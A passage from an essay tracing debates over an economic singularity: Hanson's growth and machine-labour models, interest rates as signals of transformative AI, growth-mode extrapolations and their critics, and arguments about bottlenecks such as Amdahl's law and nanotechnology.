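The measure rose by about 20 percentage points a century after 1825, and at that rate it would reach 100% around 2155. Hanson put the date near 2150 and called a singularity then "possible, though not obvious". He warned that the 1750 growth figure, which came from two countries, was very crude.

This extrapolation is the weakest part of the paper. Hanson calculated s/i from growth rates and his assumed values of p and a, rather than from measurements of s/i itself. When s/i calculated this way rises in a straight line to 100%, the formula turns growth into a hyperbola that reaches infinity on the date s/i reaches 100%. The date also depends heavily on a, which Hanson set to 1 but economists often set to 2. With a value of 2, the ceiling on s/i is 50%, and the same four rows of data give 13%, 28%, 39% and 49%. Extending the trend between 1905 and 1995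 to that ceiling would have put the singularity in about 2009.

The trend hasn't continued anyway. If it had, s/i would now be about 74%, and consumption per person would be growing by 3.2% a year. Instead, world output per person has grown by closer to 2% a year and population growth has fallen below 1%, which puts s/i at roughly 58%, the level Hanson's straight line gives for the mid-1940s.

The three equations are more useful than the date because they list conditions that must all hold. They still assume one generic kind of capital and use a value of i that Hanson chose "somewhat arbitrarily". A new technology could also change i. If AI companies kept 90% of the benefits of their investments, growth of 40% per person would require a savings fraction of 0.87.

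### Replies on the list

Within hours of the March post, Clemmensen objected that it left out the usual feedback argument, in which better technology makes technologists more productive. He argued that this could speed up progress even if people invested the same share of their income in it, and that the higher returns on innovation would attract more investment. Hanson replied within the hour that his argument did not imply slow productivity growth if productivity could rise very quickly while the return on investment stayed low.

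Clemmensen took this to mean that both of them could be right. The newest products and patents lose their value quickly, so technical knowledge could explode while its measured economic value grew slowly. Knowledge and its economic value had already been growing at different rates for a long time. When Hanson said from memory that academic knowledge doubled every decade, Clemmensen calculated that this would mean 32,000 times as many papers a year as in 1848. Hanson then checked Derek de Solla Price's book on the growth of science and found that the number of journals had doubled every 15 years since about 1730, which comes to a thousandfold increase since 1848. Consumption per person had never doubled nearly that fast.

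Hanson's concession therefore leaves most of the June paper intact. Its first equation ties the market return to growth in consumption per person. If the return stays at 5%, that growth is about 2%, regardless of progress in the laboratories. But Clemmensen had found a gap in the model, which takes the list of possible projects as given at each moment and has no equation for how research lengthens it. We therefore can't use it to predict whether better researchers would push the economy up the curve in a decade or a century.

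Others doubted that people's patience is fixed. Hanson had derived the 3% discount rate from evolution. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so a parent should value resources for a child one generation later about half as much as resources now. Lorrey thought discount rates were rising because equipment became obsolete so quickly. This confuses discounting with depreciation, which Hanson's model counts separately. A firm can write off a computer in two years without caring any less about the future.

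Kean (1999), in *Savings in a Fast-Growth Economy*, raised a better doubt. If people lived indefinitely and had built up great wealth, they could keep getting richer on lower and lower returns, and a return of 0.01% a year "might look pretty good". Hanson answered that evolution seemed to have fixed people's discount rates, so interest rates would probably not fall below about 3% unless something changed people's sense of time. Rates on safe assets have since fallen well below that, even though people still don't live indefinitely. According to a paper summarized by Brookings, the natural real rate on safe assets in advanced economies (roughly the rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances) is between 0% and 1.2%, compared with more than 7% in the early 1980s. This level doesn't refute Hanson, because his r is the return on investment in general, which is higher than the safe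 rate. The size of the fall is harder to explain. With a = 1, a drop of six points would mean that people expected their annual consumption growth to be six points lower, and nobody's expectations changed by that much. The paper gives aging populations as one cause, since people who expect to live longer save more for retirement. That shifts the supply curve, which Hanson had assumed would not move.

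There was less discussion in the journal itself. Bostrom (1998), in *Volume 2 of the JTH!*, announced the paper to the list on June 14 and invited competent readers to start an open peer commentary, but the published paper has nothing under its final heading, "Open peer commentary". Moravec's paper in the first volume had at least drawn a critique from Hanson.

### Adding machine workers

The June model doesn't treat labor separately. It counts workers' skills as another kind of capital, so a machine that could do any job would appear only as an unexplained improvement in the list of projects. Hanson addressed this on September 30, eleven days after the discussion of Vinge's essay closed. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, he told the list that he had "finally" done a formal analysis of what AIs or uploads would do to growth, wages and population (Hanson, 1998).

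Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts with an economy in which 1% more labor produces 0.25% more output, 1% more computers produces 0.02% more, and 1% more of all other capital produces 0.5% more. Population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, while the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. While people do the work, output grows at

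(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

Once computers can do every job, labor becomes something people can manufacture. Its 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02, and the slow growth of the human population drops out:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

In Hanson's model, the economy now doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If people keep a few jobs, perhaps because customers like human waiters, it doubles every 27 months.

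In *Robin Hanson*, Finney (2004) asked the list how this fitted with the June paper, in which Hanson had thought it unlikely that any single technology could quickly push the economy into fast growth. The essay Finney was forwarding, which Hanson had written for a website, mostly answers this question. About 70% of world income pays for human labor, so a cheap substitute for workers would affect nearly everything. Machine labor is therefore the sort of technology Hanson had required in the June paper, since even the worst project needs somebody to do the work.

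The two models have different purposes, though. In the later one, Hanson calculated how fast the economy grows once machines do all the work, but not how long it takes to get there. He assumed that factories can produce any machine instantly and that computer prices keep falling at their old rate. He also tried a version in which technology improves with experience, so that growth feeds on itself, much as Clemmensen had argued. In that version, the doubling time fell from 16 years to 13 months when machines took over less than 4% of labor's contribution. Hanson kept to the version without this feedback because he wanted conservative estimates. Such a large effect from such a small change mostly shows that the answer depends on the strength of the feedback, which nobody knew.

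### Interest rates as a warning

Interest rates ought to rise before fast growth arrives, because people who expect to be much richer want high returns. McCluskey reasoned on the list in March 2000 that if few investors had thought about a singularity, they were probably underestimating long-term interest rates. Hanson agreed, and added that very fast growth would look like massive inflation to a bondholder, except that real rates would "explode". He then asked which investment was the right way to bet on a small chance of very high real rates.

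Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used the same reasoning to test AI forecasts. They pointed out that expecting a disaster would raise rates too, because people who think they may soon die have little reason to save. Since 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

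Hanson's numbers can be used to show how wide a range of probabilities "unlikely" covers here. Suppose an investment makes one fixed, inflation-adjusted payment in 30 years, and the ordinary return is 5%. If investors were certain that consumption per person would grow at 2% a year for twenty years and then at 40% for ten, they would require a return of about 16% a year. If they gave this boom a 50% chance, they would require 7.3%. At a 10% chance they would require only 5.35%, because even if the boom made the payment nearly worthless, a 10% chance of that would lower today's price by only about 10%. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but weak evidence of whether they give it a one-in-ten chance. This is also why Hanson's question about the right bet was hard.

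Bond prices around particular events give similar evidence. The study described in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) looked at US yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas growing confidence in fast growth should raise them. One possible reason is that people see AI as a threat. The Minneapolis Fed notes that households worried about their jobs may save more, which holds rates down, while households that expect to be richer spend more and push rates up. Hanson's model has only one typical saver, who shares in the growth.

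Ownership could also have the opposite effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect their wealth to determine how much AI labor they will control. They compete to save beforehand, and bonds must pay much more to attract them, so one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". This objection also applies to Hanson's model, which has a single generic kind of consumption.

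Real rates have risen from their lows of the 2010s, and by 2026 analysts attributed part of the rise to AI. Barclays, in a study quoted by a Reuters columnist, expected higher productivity and large spending needs to raise the neutral rate, which neither stimulates the economy nor slows it. Metrobank's *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* quotes Chip Hughey of Truist Wealth, who blamed government debt as well as the AI build-out. Both arguments concern a rise within the normal range. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still explaining why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth.

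Investment has moved much more. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and that forecasters expected about double that in 2026. Even the 2026 figure is well under 1% of world output, whereas Hanson's savings fraction would have to rise by 14 percentage points. Four more doublings would bring it to about 10%, but firms could hardly raise that much without bidding up interest rates.

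Heavy spending doesn't show that returns are high. Wachter and Wachter warn that the firms spending heavily risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. In Hanson's account of investment races, competitors start as soon as a project promises an ordinary return, so a very large prize can attract heavy investment without making any investor rich.

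## Economic history as a series of jumps in the growth rate

Hanson was the list's most persistent critic of a sudden takeoff, but he also made one of its most dramatic forecasts. On June 5, 1998, he told the list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) that the world economy had grown in a sequence of exponential modes, long periods with a steady growth rate. The current mode had lasted about a century, with the economy doubling every 15 years. If history was a guide, a faster mode might begin within 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

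Hanson published the investment model that put a possible singularity near 2150 in the same month. Unlike that model, the growth-modes forecast extrapolates from past accelerations in growth without including their causes. The previous November, in *Understanding Economic Growth*, Hanson (1997) had urged the list to learn the economics of growth and admitted that he had been reading about it for only a day or so.

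The June post linked to a draft of Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). The paper gives September 11, 1998 as the date of its first version, so he must have put an earlier draft online by June. He was still revising it in 2000, and the forecast changed a great deal over that time.

### Three modes in two million years

Hanson needed estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The economic historian Brad De Long had worked these out from population figures. Until the last century or two, most people lived close to subsistence, so total output grew roughly in step with population. Hanson used De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onward. For earlier times, he substituted newer estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC.

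He first described the data as a sum of exponential terms:

Y = c₁·2^(t/d₁) + c₂·2^(t/d₂) + …

Each d is a doubling time, and each c sets how large its term is at the start. A slow-growing term that starts out much larger makes up nearly all of the total until a faster one overtakes it. Four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, matched the data with an average error of 1.8%. Hanson identified three of them as hunting, farming and industry. He found the 58-year term hard to interpret, and it seemed to be there only because the economy had moved from farming to industry more gradually than a simple sum of such terms allows.

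He therefore tried another way to combine an old mode x with a new mode y, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. If a is large, C stays close to whichever mode is bigger, so growth switches abruptly when y overtakes x. If a is close to zero, the switch is very gradual. The growth rate of C shows why, because it is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y, and a controls how fast the weights shift:

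g = (x^a·g_x + y^a·g_y)/(x^a + y^a)

Hanson took a large value of *a* to mean that the new mode replaces the old one, and a small value to mean that the two complement each other. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farms.

The next table gives the results from the May 2000 version of the paper, using the CES form, which Hanson preferred. The fit has an average error of 1.7%. There was no economy before the hunters, so for comparison he added the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode.

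| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Times the doubling time had halved since the previous mode | Doublings during the mode | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

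With these values of a, farming's weight in the growth rate rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, less than three of farming's doubling times. The same rise takes industry about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234, so in this version the industrial revolution is only half over. The economy of 2000 doubled about every 15 years because its growth rate was still an average of a very slow mode and one that doubles every 6.3 years.

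Neither formula can be quite literally true, because both have every mode growing from the beginning. In the plain sum, the industry term doubles every 15 years and overtakes the other terms in 1903. In 4700 BC it would have been about 10^132 times smaller, which is far less than one atom's worth of goods. Hanson suggested that a new mode might become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

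### From six years to two weeks

Suppose the next speedup resembles one of the three in the table. The new doubling time is then 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, halved 7.2, 7.3 or 7.9 times:

329/2^7.2 = 2.2 weeks

329/2^7.3 = 2.1 weeks

329/2^7.9 = 1.4 weeks

Hanson's own figures, which differ slightly because of rounding, are 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. At these rates the economy would grow a thousandfold in three to five months.

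Hanson called this a "remarkably precise" estimate, but the precision comes from the choice of formula. The plain sum has as many adjustable constants as the CES form and fits almost as well, yet it gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, close to the range he had posted in June 1998. The plain sum treats the industrial revolution as two speedups, one 15-fold and one 4-fold, while the CES form treats it as a single speedup of about 144-fold. Whether the forecast is in weeks or years depends on which of these counts is used.

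Hanson's estimates of when the next growth mode would begin vary widely. If output doubles as many times in the industrial mode as it did under hunting or farming, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. A comparison with brain growth gives 2072. Counting the doublings of each mode's own term instead of total output gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In September 1998, Hanson had summarized an earlier version of the analysis as a median forecast that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. In 2025, the world economy still took more than twenty years to double.

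He also worked out how the change might look to people living through it. He assumed a new mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks that arrives as gradually as industry did and first becomes noticeable in 2041. That year the growth rate is 6% higher than before, so 4% growth would become 4.24%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. This is a soft takeoff because it takes several years, but in the last of those years people would struggle to distinguish it from a hard one.

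Hanson later repeated the forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that past transitions had made growth 60 to 250 times faster, and that an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. Those speedups would actually shorten a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. His range of a week to a month fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years.

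### A singulatarian in spite of himself

The forecast came up on the list a week after the discussion of Vinge's essay closed. John Clark thought a singularity would happen, but he offered Hanson the counterargument that daily life in advanced countries had changed more between 1899 and 1949 than between 1949 and 1999. Finney answered that Hanson's own curve fitting suggested a doubling time of two years within the next few decades, with perhaps an even more dramatic change a few years after that. He added that it was hard to put much trust in such results without a model of why the changes should occur.

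On September 27, 1998, Hanson replied that he had never said the singularity wouldn't happen. He complained that its proponents hadn't explained what it was or offered a coherent argument for it. He called the trendline argument "the strongest case I've heard" for something like a singularity and gave it substantial credence, though he agreed with Finney that it needed a theory behind it.

He had asked Vinge and Yudkowsky for an analysis that others could check against past growth, and the trendline, despite its faults, was one. It also described a whole economy speeding up together, rather than one machine outpacing everyone else.

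By 2000 Hanson was willing to use the word "singularity" himself. On March 22, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) told the list that his revised paper "basically" predicted one in the next century, with doubling times measured in weeks. Three weeks later, announcing another revision, he called the prediction "fantastic and radical" but perhaps worth further study. In the May version he added that similar predictions would have seemed just as fantastic before each of the earlier transitions.

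### How good is the evidence for jumps?

Hanson had only three speedups to extrapolate from, and one of them compares brains with economies. His method would have predicted the most recent speedup poorly. A forecaster in 1700 who knew the brain, hunting and farming rows of the table perfectly would have predicted that the next mode would double every four to six years. That is about three times too fast, since the world economy has never sustained a doubling time much below 15 years. The forecaster would also have expected farming to last for 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, and so to give way around AD 3200, which is well over a thousand years too late.

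Hanson also tested his formulas by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and predicting the growth of the next century. Output grew 37-fold. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth, but the CES form he preferred predicted only 22-fold. Neither result directly tests the forecast of a new growth mode, since industry was well under way by 1900.

The years since 2000 are a harder test. With the constants in the table, world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, as the economy moved toward a doubling time of 6.3 years, but it only doubled. De Long's series includes an allowance for better and more varied goods, which accounts for a fourfold increase between 1800 and 2000. A similar allowance would raise actual growth from 2000 to 2019 to about 2.3-fold, still below the predicted 2.7.

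The ancient data are also poor. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, found an apparent error in the source for Hanson's figure of half a million people around 750,000 BC. The source multiplies an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometers by 0.28 people per square kilometer, which makes 9.65 million. If that figure is right, the population was larger than the roughly 4 million of 10,000 BC, and the hunting economy shrank over that period instead of growing steadily. Roodman also pointed out that the genetic evidence behind the earliest figure covers only people with descendants alive today, not everyone living then.

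These errors may matter less than they seem to. Roodman went back to the older estimates that Hanson had rejected as speculation, and they imply that the population of hunters doubled in slightly less than 224,000 years. An error of a factor of two in Hanson's doubling time would change the forecasts based on it by only a factor of two. Whether the industrial revolution is counted as one jump or two makes a far bigger difference.

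### Jumps or a smooth curve

The growth rate may have risen steadily with the size of the economy, following a hyperbola, rather than in jumps. The agricultural and industrial revolutions would then be minor deviations from the trend. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* interprets De Long's data this way, with growth rates rising roughly in proportion to world output. Hanson also tried a hyperbola. The best one had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. However, it had at most three adjustable constants, compared with eight in each of his own formulas, so we should expect it to fit less well.

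Dates extrapolated from growth curves have been unreliable. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

Roodman made the most careful attempt to rescue the idea. His model of world output includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and a small steady loss. Apart from these, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B. He estimated B at 0.55 from output since 10,000 BC, which is equivalent to a φ of 1.55 in Sandberg's rule and means that each doubling tends to take about 68% as long as the one before. In simulations starting from 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the futures, and the chance in the model that it never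 does is about 1 in 10^69. When Roodman used only the data up to 2000, the median date was 2031, sixteen years earlier.

Roodman didn't expect infinite output, but he thought his model's prediction of it showed that the world economy is less stable than economists usually assume, and could explode or collapse. When he changed the model to include natural resources that production uses up, output shot upward and then fell to zero.

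Roodman's tests give some support to Hanson's jumps. In an essay for his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman described fitting the curve to data up to 1700 and simulating later growth. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. When he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, using only data from before each date, actual output was also above the 90th percentile. Growth since 1960 has been slower than the curve predicts. An economy that moves from one exponential mode to another should speed up rapidly and then grow steadily for a long time.

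In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel doubted that the data could support either view of the distant past. He traced a standard set of population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's farming mode depends on the same estimates, by way of De Long. Garfinkel was confident only that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and he thought a one-off change explained this at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

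One commenter replied that people believe in a few separate revolutions because of the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel criticized. The commenter also noted that three exponentials fit the better data since 1500 very badly, and that a formula with twice as many constants ought to fit much better than the competing formula.

The two views of the future are more similar than they look. Roodman observed that a cascade of Hanson's revolutions would also end in a singularity. If every mode lasted ten doublings and each was 150 times faster than the last, with sharp changes between them, all the modes after the industrial one would fit into about five months. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an infinite series, and predicted that growth would reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

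If Garfinkel is right, only one jump is well documented. It shows that growth rates can change a great deal, but a single case isn't enough to predict the next rate. Any estimate of that rate has to come from a theory of what causes the jump.

### Workers that can be copied

On September 27, 1998, Hanson sketched a theory in which uploads or AIs would free the economy from the slow growth of the labor force, so that it could grow about as fast as computers improve. Three days later he announced a formal model in which the economy doubles every 18 months.

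At first the model and the trendline agreed. The trendline's median forecast was a doubling time of one to two years, and Hanson cited it as a reason not to reject the model out of hand. By May 2000 the trendline's forecast doubling time had fallen to about two weeks, some 35 times faster than the model's. To reconcile the two, Hanson could point only to versions of the model in which growth causes faster growth, and to other people's speculations about nanotechnology.

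The same paper estimates how quickly machines might take over. Hanson ranked jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers, and supposed that this advantage is three times greater for a job three-quarters of the way up the list than for one a quarter of the way up. For machines to go from doing 25% of jobs to doing 75%, the machine workforce would then have to grow 27-fold relative to the human one. Hanson calculated that, if computer prices halved every two years, this would take four years with output per person growing at a boom rate of 22% a year, and six years with ordinary growth of 2%. The estimate therefore doesn't depend much on the assumed growth rate.

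In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gave three reasons why growth would speed up. People could build machine workers much faster than they can raise and educate children, which alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of each worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. Computers would also improve faster as more people used and studied them. Hanson's argument requires only a large number of machines as intelligent as ordinary people, not the better minds that Vinge and Yudkowsky expected to drive the speedup.

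In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) connected this mechanism to the history of economic growth. For most of history, he argued, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. That loop makes growth accelerate. It broke in about 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children, and since about 1900 output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% a year. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, more output would again mean more workers, restoring the loop.

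Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, enough to double the economy in 2.6 years or less. He concluded that it was plausible by 2100 but far from certain, and that stagnation was highly plausible too, because a slowly growing population would supply few new researchers. The economists in the survey he consulted were more skeptical. On average they expected output per person to grow by 2.1% a year through 2100, and all of them were at least 90% confident that it would average less than 5%. But the survey gave them growth figures only for the twentieth century and included no questions about advanced AI.

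Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers on the loop. Once machines can do all the work, output depends on technology A and the stock of machines and other capital K:

Y = A·K^κ

Here κ measures how much extra output more capital brings. The ratio λ/β again compares how much extra research effort helps with how quickly the problems get harder. Growth accelerates if

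λ/β + κ > 1

For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a λ/β of about 0.32. Research alone would therefore fall well short of an explosion, but a κ of 0.68 or more would make up the difference. Doubling the research effort eventually makes technology 1.25 times better. If κ is 0.9, doubling the capital makes output 1.87 times larger. Together they multiply output by 2.3, so each round of reinvestment brings more than the last. The economy could then accelerate even if research faces ever-harder ideas, as in Hanson's list.

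Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument doesn't need any technological progress. They assumed that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain, and estimated that enough hardware to replace one worker would cost about $15,000. If the economy invests at least 20% of its output, as many countries already do, it grows by 30% a year just by building more machine workers and equipment for them to use. But the result depends heavily on the hardware's cost. To grow that fast, the economy would have to invest 46% of its output at $50,000 per worker, and all of it at $150,000.

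A third argument is for a shorter boom. If machines took over a large share of jobs within a few years, growth would be explosive while output jumped to a new level, even if growth slowed afterward.

In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments", Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. By their account, Davidson had tentatively given explosive growth a 30% chance, provided that someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. They took regulation seriously as an obstacle, but thought governments would probably have to keep coordinating worldwide to prevent explosive growth altogether. They considered many other objections weak because nobody had worked out how much they would slow growth. For example, land or energy might run short eventually, but nobody had shown that this would happen before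 growth reached 30% a year.

Economists have not settled on one model of how AI would affect growth. A 2020 review by Trammell and Korinek covers competing models, with outcomes ranging from a moderate speedup to infinite output in finite time. They were still revising its successor, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), in September 2025. Much of the disagreement concerns work that machines can't do, or can't do any faster. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

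## Would institutions and physical work slow it down?

In his second objection to Vinge, in 1998, Max More made his own argument about essential work that is hard to speed up. For the sake of argument, he set aside his first objection, a doubt about whether human-level machines would soon lead to much smarter ones, and supposed that a mind far beyond ours appeared suddenly within a few decades. He took Vinge to believe that everything would then change within a few weeks at most, and he found this even harder to accept than the sudden leap in intelligence.

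Max More argued that a superintelligence could not change the world alone. It would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people and firms, and unless somebody had already developed advanced nanotechnology and robots, anything it wanted to build would take time. He accepted that pure thinking might become much faster, but he expected "the speed and viscosity of the rest of the world" to hold back everything else. The superintelligence would speed up the economy a little, but it would mostly work at the pace of the big organizations it dealt with. Even if it appeared suddenly, its effects would build up continuously, in what More called a Surge. He thought computer scientists found an overnight transformation easier to imagine than economists did.

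More also expected the speed of change to depend on the number of superintelligences. He thought a few would hardly affect the economy, but a closer union of people and machines, which he considered the most likely route, could spread widely and change things faster. A shortage of superintelligences now looks unlikely, because a company that has trained one AI model can run many copies of it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a million copies forming a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". But he rejects the idea that they would transform the world in seconds or days, and notes that they may have to wait for the physical world to respond.

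More cited the office computer as evidence. Businesses had used computers for decades, he wrote, but productivity had apparently begun to improve only in the previous few years, as companies reorganized their work around the machines. The US figures fit his account. Output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, then by nearly 3% a year for about a decade, before growth slowed again.

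Hanson's argument that cheaper calculation brings only a one-time jump in output is a reason to expect this pattern. While the jump is happening, though, it looks like faster growth. Suppose AI eventually makes the economy five times larger than it would otherwise have been, and ordinary growth is 3% a year. If the change takes fifty years, growth averages 6.4% a year. If it takes ten, growth averages 21%, and if it takes one, the economy grows by 415% in that year. People would experience either a long boom or something like a singularity, depending on how quickly firms reorganized.

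More returned to the subject in 2025 in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with essays titled *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* and *The Non-Singular Singularity*.

### Friction and bottlenecks

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, put the objection in mathematical terms. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". A resistive term acts like friction in an equation. Because nothing works perfectly, he expected power failures and other glitches to interrupt any group that tried to race ahead. He thought the group would also have to protect itself against "outraged humanity", and that it could command physical power only by dealing with everyone else.

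Benford gave no equation, and his claim is not true of every kind of friction. Take a quantity x that starts at 1 and grows at the rate x², so that it becomes infinite at t = 1. Now add friction in proportion to x:

dx/dt = x² − x/2

This still becomes infinite, at t = 1.39. To prevent that, the friction has to grow faster than whatever drives the growth, as it does here:

dx/dt = x² − x³/100

With friction, x levels off at 100, but it still passes 50 at t = 1.03, just after the frictionless version would have reached infinity. Friction can therefore remove the infinity without slowing the takeoff much.

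Vinge agreed with most of what Benford wrote, but disagreed about how much posthumans would depend on the people who stayed behind. He thought it plausible that posthumans would soon have their own infrastructure and wouldn't much need those people. In the same reply, he predicted an era of "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure, in which new technologies would be so much better, and so easy to install, that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested heavily in the old ones.

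In his June 1998 paper on investment, Hanson gave economic reasons to expect a slower singularity. Most production needs land, raw materials, energy, specialized workers and machines, ways to reach customers, somewhere to put the waste, and approval from regulators. Making one of these much better usually improves the final product only slightly, and an input that keeps improving more slowly than the others eventually limits what they can contribute. For example, if electricity cost almost nothing to generate, the economy would hardly change in the short run, because most of what consumers pay for is transporting it. Hanson also cited the slow and expensive training of people who understand both computers and the field in which a business wants to use them.

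Hanson suspected that enthusiasts had seen how fast computers were improving, loosely assumed that most of the economy is basically computation, and concluded that the economy must soon double as fast as computer performance did. He thought they were overlooking physical processes that take a fixed amount of time.

Of his two examples, the one about electricity has held up better. Someone still has to build the power lines, whereas an AI system that knows both programming and accounting can do some of the work of the scarce professional he had in mind.

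In September 1998 Finney worried that new ideas might come out of the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push forward as fast as they could, some would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. He called this "social shear" and added that shear strain in materials often ends in a sudden break.

Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbs change had long been one of the limits on economic growth. Yudkowsky also thought shear described the present, but he didn't expect it to last. He argued that unstable systems that feed on themselves generally go all the way to one side or the other. Nanotechnology controlled by a superhuman mind would therefore take over the whole world or none of it, and would not stop at the rich countries.

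### How much of the work stays slow?

More and Yudkowsky were disagreeing about a quantity that we can write down. Suppose a share f of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays as slow as before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. By the same law, if machines do 80% of the work a thousand times faster and the rest continues at its old speed, the whole job goes only about 5 times faster. If they do 99% of it that fast, the job goes about 91 times faster.

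| Share of the work that speeds up | Ten-year project, if that share goes 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 40 days | 37 days |
| 99.9% | 1 year | 7 days | 4 days |

Once the machines are a thousand times faster, making them a million times faster saves little time unless almost all of the work speeds up too. This supports More's argument, because Vinge and Yudkowsky had both emphasized how fast machines would think. But if only 1% of the work stays slow, a decade of progress still takes about six weeks.

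The slow share of research can also shrink. A fast thinker would have good reason to work on whatever was holding it up, perhaps by replacing some experiments with simulations or designing quicker laboratory equipment. Suppose 20% of research is slow at first, this share halves every year, and the rest takes no time. Research is then 5 times as fast as before at the start and 160 times as fast five years later. Those five years produce about 220 years of progress at the old pace, compared with 25 if the slow share had stayed at 20%.

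The formula assumes that nobody can make up for slow work by doing more of the fast work. In an economy, they sometimes can. A company with unlimited cheap engineering might design a product that needs less testing. We can include this with the CES form that Hanson used to combine growth modes:

Y = ((1 − f)·1^a + f·k^a)^(1/a)

Here a measures how easily fast work can replace slow work. Setting a to −1 gives Amdahl's law again, and with f = 0.8 and k = 1,000, output rises 5-fold. As a approaches zero, substitution becomes easier and the same speedup raises output 251-fold. If the two are perfect substitutes (a = 1), output rises 800-fold. If substitution is impossible, output doesn't rise at all. The gain therefore depends on how replaceable the slow work is, as well as on how much of it there is.

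### Nanotechnology as fast infrastructure

On September 8, 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that progress is "obviously" proportional to processor speed, all else being equal. He added in parentheses that this requires either that problem-solving be the main bottleneck or that people have tools for manipulating matter that are as fast as the processor. More and Hanson denied that problem-solving was the main bottleneck, so Yudkowsky's forecast depended on the tools, which he called fast infrastructure. His usual example was nanotechnology.

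Nanotechnology was attractive because its machines could copy themselves. Turning one gram of machinery into a billion tons takes about fifty doublings, which is two days if the machines copy themselves every hour. It would take half a century if each copy took a year, as it might for a complex of robots and factories. In the first case, More's partners and suppliers matter much less, because a superintelligence with such machines would need only raw materials and energy.

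Yudkowsky considered nanotechnology less important than enhanced intelligence. In a 1996 letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, he called technologies for enhancing intelligence far more powerful. He shared the letter with the list in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996). In his account of seed AI, the leap in intelligence came first and made the fast infrastructure possible.

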